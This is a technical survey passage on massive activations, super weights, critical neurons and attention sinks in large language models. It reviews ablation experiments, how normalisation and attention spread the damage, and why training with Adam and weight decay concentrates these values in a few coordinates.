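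To check whether a single run of the model is enough to find spikes, researchers ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes every time, and the next most frequent position did so in 63% of passages. The list stopped changing after about 100 passages.

Changing super weights without zeroing them can also harm a model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 super weights and froze everything else, both OLMo models fell to about 25% on ARC-Easy. This training changed the super weights by only 8% on average and 31% at most. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised OLMo-1B from 60.65% to 64.18%, though in a single run.

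### The rows behind the first spike

Oh and colleagues intervened one step earlier. They fed a model the BOS token, went to the layer where massive activations first appear, and picked the units whose gate and up outputs had the largest products. They call these units' rows in the gate and up projection matrices "massive weights". In Llama-3-8B, the rows for the top five units contain 40,960 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

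They then ran two ablations on that layer. One zeroed the rows of the top five units, and the other zeroed every row except those, which removes thousands of times as many weights. The table gives WikiText perplexity and the average accuracy on five tests, where guessing would give around 40%.

| Model | Intact | Top five units zeroed | Only the top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75; 73.0% | 104.57; 39.4% | 10.15; 71.0% |
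| Llama-3-70B | 2.68; 80.1% | 11,135.81; 38.9% | 3.47; 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.41; 81.3% | 1,785.56; 38.1% | 2.47; 76.4% |

Keeping five units out of thousands preserves most of Llama-3-8B's accuracy, while removing those five reduces it to chance. Oh and colleagues infer that pre-training concentrates on the massive weights. A simpler interpretation is that the model needs the constant that this block writes but can do without most of its other output. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping one unit was almost enough, as one would expect if a single direction triggers all the massive activations. The 70-billion-parameter models needed about 30.

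Both deletion studies tested Llama-3-8B. Zeroing three super weights raised its perplexity to infinity, while zeroing the rows of five units raised it to 104.57, although the second edit should remove at least as much. The studies measured perplexity differently (the intact model had 5.75 in the first and 7.44 in the second), and the infinite value may only mean that the arithmetic overflowed. The two edits had nearly the same effect on ARC-Easy, reducing accuracy to 25.1% and 29.1%.

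The effect varied more between model families than between sizes. Mistral-7B broke down once five units were zeroed. Mixtral has eight feed-forward blocks per layer and routes each token to two of them. In the edited layer, it routes the BOS token overwhelmingly to one block, so the ablation targeted only that block. Zeroing 50 of that block's units reduced accuracy considerably, but the model did not break down.

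Even removing the entire $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ matrices in the layer did little harm to Gemma 2. These models normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Their large values build up over many layers, so editing one layer cannot show whether the models depend on them.

A model can also learn to depend less on these weights. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for 579 steps with DoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In a second version, they also randomly zeroed 80% of the massive weights at the start of training and lowered this share to zero by the end. Both versions scored about 76% before the researchers zeroed the top three units. Afterward, the ordinary version scored 40.3% and the version trained with random zeroing scored 72.7%. With LoRA, a similar method, the benefit was much smaller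 (47.7% with random zeroing, 40.4% without). So the collapse depends on how the rest of the model has learned to use these units, as it did with BERT's outlier dimensions.

### Critical neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage procedure to look for the smallest set of neurons whose removal cripples a language model. They did not set out to study outliers.

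1. Run the model on a text, then run it 100 times with random noise added to the token embeddings. Score each neuron by how much its activation changes on average, in absolute terms, and rank all neurons by this score.
2. Set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on. Stop when perplexity on the text is ten times its original value.

Using a 30-token text, the procedure found between 3 and 45 neurons in each of 21 models, mostly outputs of $W_{\text{down}}$ in the first and last layers. Removing them had the following effect on WikiText-103 perplexity in six of the models.

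| Model | Neurons zeroed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1,480,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The abstract combines the most striking results from different models. It describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose perplexity rises "by up to 20 orders of magnitude", but that increase occurs in Gemma-7B, and the 72B model's perplexity rises by a factor of about 2,200. The paper also counts neurons very broadly. Its figures imply about 226 million in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose feed-forward blocks have fewer than half a million units in total.

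Qin and colleagues say their result differs from super weights because removing single weights only reduces accuracy, while removing critical neurons destroys the model's language ability. The replication contradicts their claim about single weights, since removing just one gave Mistral-7B infinite perplexity and an ARC-Easy score at chance.

In a 70-billion-parameter model, they found the same three critical neurons with 16 texts in five languages. The sets of critical neurons they identified also worked on other versions of the same base models. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they zeroed every possible subset of the four critical neurons. Removing any three raised the smaller model's perplexity from 17.92 to at most 24.85, whereas removing all four raised it to 1,585,571. They conclude that critical neurons work as a tightly coupled circuit.

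### Critical neurons or writers of a constant?

Each of these findings would also be expected if the neurons' only essential function were to write the massive activations. These activations are nearly the same in every text, and most survive fine-tuning. Step-up and step-down blocks are usually in the first and last layers. Gemma-7B is by far the worst affected model both here and in the experiments of Owen and colleagues, who zeroed its massive activations directly.

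The sudden collapse also fits this explanation. Removing the larger of a token's two massive activations in LLaMA2-7B only halves the token's root-mean-square size, so its ordinary coordinates are still close to zero after normalisation. Removing both reduces the size to about 0.2, and the ordinary coordinates jump to around 1. If each of a few neurons could keep the root-mean-square size large on its own, the collapse would occur only when all of them were deleted, even if they exchanged no information.

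The ranking also favours neurons with large values. The noise has a standard deviation of 5, far above the typical embedding value in most of these models, so it practically replaces the text. If a massive activation of 300 disappears under the noise, its neuron scores 300, higher than a neuron with ordinary values can score. The activation may well disappear, because tokens with nearly random embeddings are the ones that fail to trigger massive activations.

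One comparison in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, however, suggests that the critical neurons are not simply those with the largest activations. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 neurons, starting with those that had the largest activations, and perplexity rose far less than when they zeroed the handful they had identified as critical. Comparing the coordinates of the critical neurons with those of the massive activations would settle whether they are the same. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this would mean checking whether 788, 1384 and 4062 are among the five critical coordinates.

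Qin and colleagues say that they ruled out "scale outliers". Their main test repeats the ablation in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, in three models. The perplexities agree almost exactly across formats (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reaches 1.59 million each time), which is good evidence that rounding error doesn't cause the collapse. But the test doesn't rule out massive activations as the cause, because an activation of 2,622 has the same value in all three formats and deleting it should do the same damage in each.

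The researchers report that masking the neurons changed the "RMSNorm values" by exactly zero in every layer. But masking also raised perplexity to over a million, so it must have changed the hidden states, and their size could hardly have stayed exactly the same in every layer. The researchers may have measured something that masking cannot change, such as the learned gains or the size of a vector that RMSNorm has just rescaled.

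In the other check, they removed the normalisation from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at a time, and the ablated model still had perplexities between about 67,000 and 3.8 million. They take this as evidence that the collapse comes from a loss of semantic information. However, each test left all the other normalisations in place, and the table does not include perplexity with a normalisation removed but the neurons intact.

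In the most informative experiment, the researchers multiplied the activations of the critical neurons by various factors. They ran it for another purpose, to confirm that zero is the most destructive setting.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,295.62 | 12.50 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194.29 | 11,939.63 |
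| 0 | 3,850,229.56 | 21,947.56 |
| −1 | 25.81 | 126.33 |
| −5 | 189.28 | 401.31 |

Halving the activations does little harm, and even reversing their sign does far less harm than setting them to zero. This suggests that the model depends mainly on the activations being large, rather than on their exact values. When all the massive activations of a token shrink by half, RMSNorm divides by a number that is also about half as large, so the next block receives almost the same vector. Scaling them by a factor of 5 fits this explanation less well, since it badly damages one model and barely affects the other.

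Qin and colleagues halved the critical neurons without harming the model, which seems to conflict with the finding that OLMo models failed after much smaller changes to their super weights. The results may differ because halving multiplied all the critical neurons by the same factor, which preserves the ratios between them, whereas training changed each weight separately. The experiments also used different models, so this explanation is a guess.

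Zero ablation cannot distinguish a neuron that processes language from one that writes a constant the model needs, because it removes both the information and the constant. Scaling the neuron's output cannot distinguish them either, since any nonzero factor preserves some of both. Replacing the output with a fixed value would, as replacing the massive activations with their mean did in LLaMA2. If each critical neuron always wrote its average value for the first token and a separate average for later tokens, the constant would remain but the neuron could no longer carry information about the text. Qin and colleagues did not try this, and they leave open how their neurons relate to attention sinks.

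## How the loss of a few numbers disables the whole model

Zeroing the massive activations of LLaMA2-13B changes two numbers, both at the first token. It leaves the other tokens' hidden states unchanged, and the prediction made at the first token hardly affects the average loss over a text of 4,096 tokens. The damage must therefore reach the other tokens through attention, starting with the normalisation before each attention block.

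### The edited token after normalisation

Return to the earlier example of a first-token vector in LLaMA2-7B, with two values of magnitude 2,622 and 1,547, but suppose this time that the other 4,094 are all around 0.5 (an assumed figure). The root-mean-square size is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2{,}622^2 + 1{,}547^2 + 4{,}094 \times 0.5^2}{4{,}096}} \approx 47.6$$

Without the two large entries, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4{,}094 \times 0.5^2}{4{,}096}} \approx 0.5$$

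RMSNorm divides every coordinate by this number.

| After division | Intact | Two entries zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| The two large coordinates | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Each ordinary coordinate | 0.0105 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary coordinates' share of the squared length | 0.01% | 100% |

With the edit, every ordinary coordinate reaches the next block about 95 times larger than it would otherwise. The learned gain does not change this factor, because it multiplies a given coordinate by the same number with or without the edit. If the ordinary values were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the factor would be about 240. The divided vector has a length of 64 (the square root of 4,096) in either case, so the next block gets an input of the same size but with completely different content.

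In LLaMA2-7B, the middle blocks add only small values to the two outlier coordinates, so after a single edit the massive activations presumably stay missing for most of the remaining 30 layers. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the 960 heads in those 30 layers compute nearly four million attention weights on the first token.

### The sink token's key and value

A token's key is the sum of the rows of the head's key matrix, each weighted by one coordinate of the normalised vector. In the intact model, only two rows count:

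$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx 55.1\,w_a - 32.5\,w_b$$

Here $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows for the two outlier coordinates, and the minus sign reflects the opposite signs of the two massive activations. The value vector has the same form but uses rows from the value matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of sink tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions, whereas a head in LLaMA2-7B has 128.

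The key is therefore almost the same in every text. In the example, the normalised vectors of two first tokens would have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 even if their ordinary coordinates were unrelated. This matches measurements of LLaMA2-7B by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which the vectors of tokens with massive activations differ before the step-up block and are nearly identical after it. Shi and colleagues saw the same stability in Qwen3-4B across inputs from several tasks.

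An attention head can easily produce queries that match a fixed key. Sun, Chen and colleagues report that attention scores between ordinary tokens in LLaMA2-7B tend to be negative, while scores for the sink tokens are slightly positive. After the softmax, this difference gives the sink tokens most of the attention.

Zeroing the massive activations removes both of their rows from the sum. The other 4,094 rows remain, weighted by coordinates that depend on the first word of the text. As a result, the heads' queries no longer match the key, and the value vector carries information about the first word instead of being nearly constant, as it was during training.

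This last step is different if the text starts with a BOS token. A BOS token in first position can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same in every text, before and after the edit. Zeroing then replaces one constant key with another. Yet Owen and colleagues found that the Llama 3.2 models collapse in this setting too, so a constant key is not enough. It has to be the particular key that the heads' queries fit. (For the same reason, setting a BOS token's massive activations to their mean changes nothing, so that edit is no test of whether the model needs their variation.)

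### The implicit bias

Sun, Chen and colleagues split a head's output for token $t$ into two sums, where $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \in C} A_{t,i}\,v_i \;+ \sum_{i \notin C} A_{t,i}\,v_i$$

They computed both sums for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in LLaMA2-7B, where $C$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum was nearly identical for all later tokens. It was also very similar across four other prompts within each layer they compared (3, 15 and 30).

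LLaMA2's attention has no bias parameter, but its heads get much the same effect by attending to tokens whose value vectors never change. Sun, Chen and colleagues call this effect an implicit bias.

The first sum is strictly constant only if the attention is constant too. If the tokens in $C$ share one value vector $v_{\text{sink}}$ and together receive a share $a$ of the attention, the two sums are the terms $a\,v_{\text{sink}}$ and $(1-a)\,m$ from the formula for eviction. The first term's direction is fixed, but its length varies with $a$. Zeroing the massive activations changes both terms.

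### A causal test in Llama 3

If this chain is right, a model without massive activations should lose its sinks. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the BOS token. They kept the attention block's contribution and left all other tokens alone:

$$x_{\text{BOS}}^{(\ell+1)} = x_{\text{BOS}}^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_{\text{BOS}})$$

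Normally, the BOS vector becomes at least a hundred times as long as the vectors of other tokens. After the ablation, its length stayed within a factor of two of theirs, and the sink rate fell to zero from between 0.85 and 1.0.

Oh and colleagues had traced this model's massive activations to the second layer, not the first. The two findings can both be right if the second layer's block responds to the BOS vector only after the first layer has turned it in a particular direction. In that case, the ablation would have prevented the massive activations from forming.

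*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that held the three massive coordinates of Llama 3 8B at zero or at the layer's median value after every block, with random coordinates as a control. Average attention to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token from layer 3 onward fell from 0.675 to 0.049. The loss rose in every model tested, although the sample was only eight sequences.

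The same study concludes that the sink in models with LayerNorm depends on something other than these coordinates. The evidence on GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, is mixed. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* reports that the sink weakened when the researchers zeroed the three columns of the key matrices that read the massive coordinates, while zeroing three random columns had almost no effect.

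### Compression

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also measured how far the hidden states of a text concentrate in a few directions. They treat the hidden state as a matrix with one row per token and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

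It is zero if all rows lie along one direction, and it reaches its maximum, $\log r$, if the matrix is spread evenly over $r$ directions. In the intact Llama 3 8B, the entropy drops to 0.02 bits in the middle layers, which the paper calls compression. After the ablation it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5. (The paper also calls this entropy normalised, so 0.5 may mean half of the maximum. If it really means half a bit, one direction still accounts for at least 89% of the total.)

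Massive activations force the entropy down by simple arithmetic. Let $M$ be the squared length of the sink token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The paper proves that $\sigma_1^2 \ge M$, so

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

In the RMSNorm example, $M$ is about 9.27 million, and $R$ is about 1.02 million for 1,000 ordinary tokens with coordinates around 0.5. The single sink token therefore raises $p_1$ to at least 90%.

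The rise in entropy after the ablation is therefore weak evidence about how the model works. Leaving the BOS row out of the calculation would presumably also raise the entropy, without any change to the model. The disappearance of the sinks is the more important result because it does not follow from the definitions in this way.

The ablation's effect varied by model. Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M build up their massive activations in more than one stage. Removing one stage reduced the compression only partly, and eliminating it required editing two layers of Qwen2-7B and four of Pythia-410M. In some models, which the paper does not name, the sinks persisted even though the compression was gone. Capping Pythia-410M's massive activations at progressively lower values raised the entropy and generally weakened the sinks, but the effect on the sinks was less predictable.

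Gemma-7B reaches a similar state differently. All its token vectors start out long, and the early layers shrink every vector except BOS's instead of enlarging BOS's. The findings on OpenAI's gpt-oss models conflict. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find massive activations and a sink at BOS in the 20-billion-parameter version, despite its learned term in the softmax. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, report that gpt-oss has neither.

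Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report perplexity for their ablated models. Their experiment is good evidence that the attention sinks in Llama 3 8B depend on massive activations, but it does not show whether losing the sinks causes a model to collapse.

### Three accounts of the collapse

Zeroing the massive activations removes a constant, changes the scale of a token's other coordinates and can eliminate the attention sinks. Each of these effects could explain the collapse.

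The model may fail because the ablation removes a constant vector, $a\,v_{\text{sink}}$, that the heads add to every token and later layers rely on. If so, zeroing only the sink's value vectors should do about as much harm as zeroing the massive activations. Reversing the vector's sign should do even more harm, since the error would be twice as large.

If the change of scale causes the damage, it does so through the sink token's ordinary coordinates, which normalisation no longer suppresses. Later layers then receive strong signals from this token that they never received in training. Any edit that keeps the token's root-mean-square size large should be fairly harmless, even if it alters the massive activations. Qiu and colleagues argue for a broader version of this idea, in which outliers mainly rescale everything else, with outlier coordinates acting through RMSNorm and outlier tokens through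 softmax.

The model may fail because it loses its attention sinks. Attention would then move to other tokens, and the heads would write far too much into the residual stream. If this explanation is right, removing the sinks should harm the model even if the massive activations stay in place, and a model that keeps its sinks should still work without massive activations. One could test the second prediction on models trained with V-scale, which, according to *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), preserves sinks but strongly reduces massive activations.

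The table compares how the main edits affect each factor. Its last row is based on the unconfirmed assumption that the critical neurons identified by Qin and colleagues are the ones that produce the massive activations.

| Edit | Constant | Size of the sink token | Sinks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activations zeroed | Lost | Much smaller | Lost in Llama 3 8B | LLaMA2 collapses |
| Massive activations set to their mean | Kept | Kept | Presumably kept | No harm |
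| First tokens evicted | Lost | Token absent | Lost | LLaMA2 collapses |
| Sink's value zeroed in high-sink heads | Lost in those heads | Kept at first | Kept at first | No harm in Qwen3 |
| Critical neurons reversed in sign | Reversed | Kept | Unknown | Far less harm than zeroing |

Mean replacement cannot distinguish between the accounts because it preserves all three factors. Eviction is more useful because it harmed LLaMA2-13B about as much as zeroing did, even though it left no token with enlarged coordinates. A model can therefore collapse without a change of scale.

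The results for value vectors count against the missing-constant explanation, at least in Qwen3. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained on a task where some tokens have to pass through unchanged. Zeroing the sink's already small value vector left the error at 0.019, while redirecting the attention to other tokens raised it to 0.144. Giving the sink an ordinary value vector also did damage, changing the output of the queries that use the sink about twice as much as redirecting their attention did. Zeroing massive activations could do harm in the same way if heads keep attending to a token whose value vector is no longer small.

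The sign-reversal result supports the change-of-scale explanation, because if the harm came from a missing constant, reversing the neurons' signs should do more harm than zeroing them. The result is also harder to explain by the loss of attention sinks, since a reversed key should repel the queries that the original key attracted.

Training experiments also suggest that massive activations matter because of the sinks. Qiu and colleagues trained models with two billion parameters while capping all values in the residual stream. With a cap of 100 or less, training failed. When they added a learned gate to each attention block, so that the block could reduce its output without a sink, even a cap of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003. But these models adapted to the cap from the start, so the results may not apply to a trained model that suddenly loses its massive activations.

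*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) comes closer to an ablation. It reports that LLaMA2 models keep a low loss without many of the directions that determine their output scores, as long as attention sinking is preserved. But preserving the sinks in these models probably also preserves the massive activations, the constant and the scale.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes one factor while holding the other two fixed in a model that is known to collapse. One could do this in LLaMA2-7B by zeroing the massive activations while keeping RMSNorm's divisor at 47.6. The ordinary coordinates would stay near 0.01, so the sink's key and value would both be close to zero. A key of zero gives a score of zero, but the sink might still receive most of the attention, because scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative. In that case, the experiment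 would remove only the constant.

In the nearest published result, Shi and colleagues masked the first token's entire input to attention in Qwen3-4B, in the layers after its massive activations appear. The average score on five tests fell from 64.43 to 37.89, with four of the five near chance. But with the same mask, a version fine-tuned on mathematics still solved 38% of Math500 problems, compared with 43% without it, so it did not collapse the way LLaMA2-7B does. Owen and colleagues did not include Qwen models in their zeroing experiments, so there is no baseline for how badly zeroing would affect Qwen3-4B.

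A second design would exchange keys and values between two runs of LLaMA2-7B, one intact and one with its massive activations zeroed. In the first condition, every later layer would use the sink tokens' keys from the intact run and their values from the edited run. The second condition would swap these sources. If perplexity stays near 5.47 in the first condition but rises sharply in the second, the lost sinks cause the damage. If the first condition does the damage instead, the changed values are the cause. Repeating that condition with the values set to zero would then show whether the damage comes from losing the constant that the original values supplied or from the new signal that replaces it.

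## Why training concentrates these roles in so few places

Massive activations develop during training, not by design. The architecture of LLaMA2-7B treats its 4,096 coordinates alike, and training starts from random weights, yet the finished model has an attention sink at the first token and a few enormous values on that token. Explaining this requires answering three questions: what the model gains from a sink, why the sink token's values grow so large, and why they sit in one or two coordinates instead of spreading over all of them. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately, and their answers vary in quality.

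### What a sink is good for

The most common explanation is that sinks let a head add almost nothing to the residual stream. The head's attention weights must sum to one, but it can put most of that weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Quantizable Transformers*, and Gu and colleagues made a similar argument. As Qiu and colleagues note, Gu and colleagues also found that sinks disappear in models with sigmoid attention, which weighs each token separately, so the weights don't have to sum to one.

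If this explanation is right, a model with another way to silence a head should not need sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this with gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues had studied in 2025. A gate multiplies the attention output by a learned factor, so it can reduce the output directly. In their seven-billion-parameter model without gates, 46.0% of the heads had a sink. Giving each head a gate that depended on the current hidden state reduced this to 6.4%. Other gates had less effect: 41.3% of heads had a sink when the gate was a learned constant, 41.1% when it depended only on a token's position, and 31.1% when it depended only on the token's embedding.

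An attention head needs to be quiet in some contexts and active in others. A sink makes this possible because its share of attention can change with every query.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) gives a different reason. Attention adds a mixture of other tokens' vectors to each token, and over many layers this can make the tokens so alike that the model can no longer distinguish them. In McClendon and colleagues' summary of the proposal, sinks guard against this collapse in long contexts because attention that goes to the first token does not mix the others. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* extends the idea, arguing that sinks limit mixing among the ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest.

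Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead connect sinks to short-range prediction. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. As a made-up example of how a sink could help such a head, suppose that 3,000 distant tokens each score 0, the sink scores 10, and a nearby token scores 12 when it is relevant. The nearby token then gets 87% of the attention and the distant ones share less than 2%. When no nearby token is relevant, the sink gets 88% of the attention, all of which would otherwise go to the 3,000 irrelevant tokens.

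To test this explanation, they trained models on the same kind of text but computed the loss only at certain positions.

| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

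Making the texts 16 times as long barely changed the share of heads with a sink, but that share fell almost to zero in models that never had to predict early tokens, which have little context before them. These results fit poorly with the over-mixing account, because the danger of mixing should grow with the length of the text.

The short-range account doesn't fully explain the result either, because a token at position 3,000 also depends on the words just before it and has many more distant tokens to ignore. Early tokens may differ because they have few others to attend to, and the first token is the only one they can all attend to. The experiment doesn't show what the heads do instead when they train only on late positions.

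A head also needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced each head from 128 dimensions to 8, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 4.1%, although perplexity also rose from 10.1 to 11.3.

### Why the sink token's values grow so large

A useful sink needs a stable key, and massive activations provide one because they dominate the token's vector after normalisation. This explains why they should be large compared with the token's other coordinates, but the forward computation gives little reason for values in the thousands. Once massive activations make up 99.99% of the squared length, as in the LLaMA2-7B example, doubling them barely changes the next block's input.

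In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao look for the reason in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each activation affected the loss. The result is a gradient for each activation, and training uses the gradients to adjust the weights. For one head, the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} A_{t,s}\,\nabla_{o_t} L$$

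where $A_{t,s}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $o_t$ is the head's output for token $t$. Attention weights carry information forward from $s$ to $t$, and the same weights carry gradients back from $t$ to $s$.

If each token in a 2,048-token text gives half of its attention to the first token, and all the output gradients are identical, the first token's value vector receives 1,024 times that gradient, while an ordinary token's receives about half of it on average. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and the first token's value vector receives only about 23 times the size of a single gradient. Chen and colleagues call a token where gradients pile up a gradient sink.

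They measured the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B and smaller models of their own. The first token's gradient at the normalised input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times as large as that of the other early tokens. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, because that token can attend only to itself whatever its query is.

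Massive activations weaken this gradient on its way back through RMSNorm. If $h$ is the token's vector and $y = \text{RMSNorm}(h)$, then

$$\lVert \nabla_h L \rVert \le \frac{g_{\max}}{\text{RMS}(h)}\,\lVert \nabla_y L \rVert$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest entry of the learned gain in absolute size. Since RMSNorm divides by the vector's size, a small change to a large vector hardly affects the result. In the earlier example, the first token's root-mean-square size was 47.6 with its massive activations and about 0.5 without them, so the upper limit on the gradient is about 95 times lower with them. This applies only to the gradient that comes back through the block. The gradient that travels along the residual stream itself passes unchanged.

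The inequality shows that large activations would limit the gradient at the sink, but not that training creates them for this reason. Gradient descent lowers the loss and doesn't directly reward a small gradient.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran an intervention. They trained models with V-scale, which replaces each value vector $v$ by

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

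with $C$ a learned constant for each head. Long value vectors pass almost unchanged. Short ones, such as those of sink tokens, shrink, and so do their gradients. If $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is a tenth of $C$, for example, most of the gradient falls to 9% of its size. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical excess of the first token's gradient fell from a factor of 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks remained, and the massive activations became much smaller.

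V-scale also changes the forward computation, so Chen and colleagues trained another model that left the value vectors unchanged and modified only their gradients. Massive activations shrank about as much as with V-scale, and substantial sinks remained. This is the best evidence that the gradients matter, because this model and the unmodified one compute the same function of their weights and differ only in how they learn them. The experiments cover only Llama-like models with up to one billion parameters, and they test the gradient-only change only at 300 million.

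*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) uses the same account to explain why gated attention suppresses massive activations. A gate on a head's output also scales down the gradient that returns to the sink's value vector, even if the attention weights stay the same.

The gradient account gives a reason for large activations but no upper limit. McClendon and colleagues, who point this out, propose that weight decay supplies the limit. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. If $w$ stands for the weights that write a massive activation, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay, the optimiser AdamW makes the update

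$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w)$$

where $\tilde g$ is a rescaled version of the gradient. The activation grows as long as the push from $\tilde g$ exceeds the pull of $\lambda w$. Suppose that its magnitude $m$ is proportional to the size of $w$, and that the push weakens as $c/m$. At the peak the two balance:

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/2}$$

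By this rule, four times as much weight decay should halve the peak, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.5. McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model with different amounts of decay and measured −0.51. They chose the $c/m$ form to fit this exponent, so the agreement alone is weak evidence for it. But a push of $c/m$ also implies that the weights grow with the square root of training time, and the researchers observed this growth before the peak.

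The rule fails after the peak, when the activation declines even though the weights that write it keep growing. McClendon and colleagues do not know why. Without weight decay, they saw no peak. This fits a result from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who used a much larger model and found that its largest activation was 3,818 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 12,275 with none.

### Why the values sit in single coordinates

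Neither gradients nor weight decay explains why one coordinate is 2,622 while its neighbours are 0.5. RMSNorm scales a vector by its total length, however that length is distributed across coordinates. The two massive activations at LLaMA2-7B's first token give that token's vector a length of about 3,044. A vector of the same length spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates would have 47.6 in each. No value would exceed 100, so by the usual definition the model would have no massive activations.

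A model's large values can be spread over many coordinates without changing its output. After moving the learned gains into the matrices that follow them, one can rotate every vector in the residual stream and rotate the weight matrices to match. Some model compression methods use such rotations to remove outliers. Since the architecture barely favors one set of axes over another, something in training must create the preference.

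According to McClendon and colleagues, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage et al., 2023) ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error as causes of the alignment and traced it to Adam, the optimiser used in some form to train most language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If one weight steadily receives a gradient of 10 and another a gradient of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far, while Adam moves both by about the same amount. Adam's step therefore depends on the axes used to write the weights, unlike that of plain gradient descent.

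Adam's scaling also keeps the large coordinates from shrinking. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues compared weight decay with the push that grows the weights behind each large coordinate. With the raw gradient, this push was about 0.0001, far below the decay of 0.01. After Adam's scaling, it exceeded the decay for the large coordinates but stayed near zero for random ones.

Models trained with other optimisers support this explanation. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, Park and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with an optimiser meant to avoid favouring particular axes. McClendon and colleagues report that the resulting model, which had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, did not develop the usual outliers. But changing the optimiser alters more than the treatment of axes, so this is a less clean test than the backward-only version of V-scale.

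*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He et al., 2024) seems to contradict Elhage and colleagues on normalisation. Qiu and colleagues cite it for the view that normalisation itself causes outlier dimensions, which persist even without LayerNorm's learned weights. The two findings are compatible if normalisation makes it useful for a token to have a long vector and Adam makes that length build up along a few axes. Adam is not enough by itself, since Qiu and colleagues used it to train models with much smaller activations.

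Concentration also increases during training. In Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates held 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end. Their share rose because the middle-sized coordinates shrank one after another, reducing the total, while the top three kept most of their size.

Why some coordinates survive remains unknown. McClendon and colleagues found that the coordinates that survived received similar pushes to those that didn't, and which ones survive differs between random seeds.

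At step 16,000, removing any one of the three largest coordinates lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08. The coordinates compensate for one another, so ablating only one understates their importance.

### Training models without the outliers

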